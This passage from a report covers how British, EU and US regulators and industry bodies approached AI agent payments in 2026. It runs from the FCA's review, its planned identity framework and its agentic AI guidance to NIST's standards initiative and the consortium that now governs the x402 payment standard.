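The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, moved further during the year. In March it said it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step beyond its usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In July it published a review by one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, who recommended looking for gaps in what the FCA can regulate (Pinsent Masons). Mills also called for trusted ways to identify both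 the agent and the person who authorized it. He acknowledged that Britain has no definition of agent identity and warned that private standards might not work together, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

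In late November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A financial firm stays responsible for its AI systems even if another company supplies them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms also have to work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments. A technology company may need a license if its agent moves money or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. A few days later the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). These steps don't settle who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person.

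The European Union has contributed mostly general laws that agents can use. Besides eIDAS, it has rules on crypto-assets that give banks a legal basis for dealing in stablecoins and require licensed crypto companies to check their customers much as banks do. Payment companies are going ahead without more specific rules. Birch reports that Mastercard has enabled all its European card issuers for agent payments.

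In the United States, the federal government had issued no rules of its own on agent payments by late August, according to International Business Times. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, started an initiative on standards for agents in February (PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026)). In July, a foundation with 40 members took over the x402 payment standard. The foundation's leading members include Coinbase, Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. Companies that earn money from agents' payments therefore now govern one of the main standards for making them.
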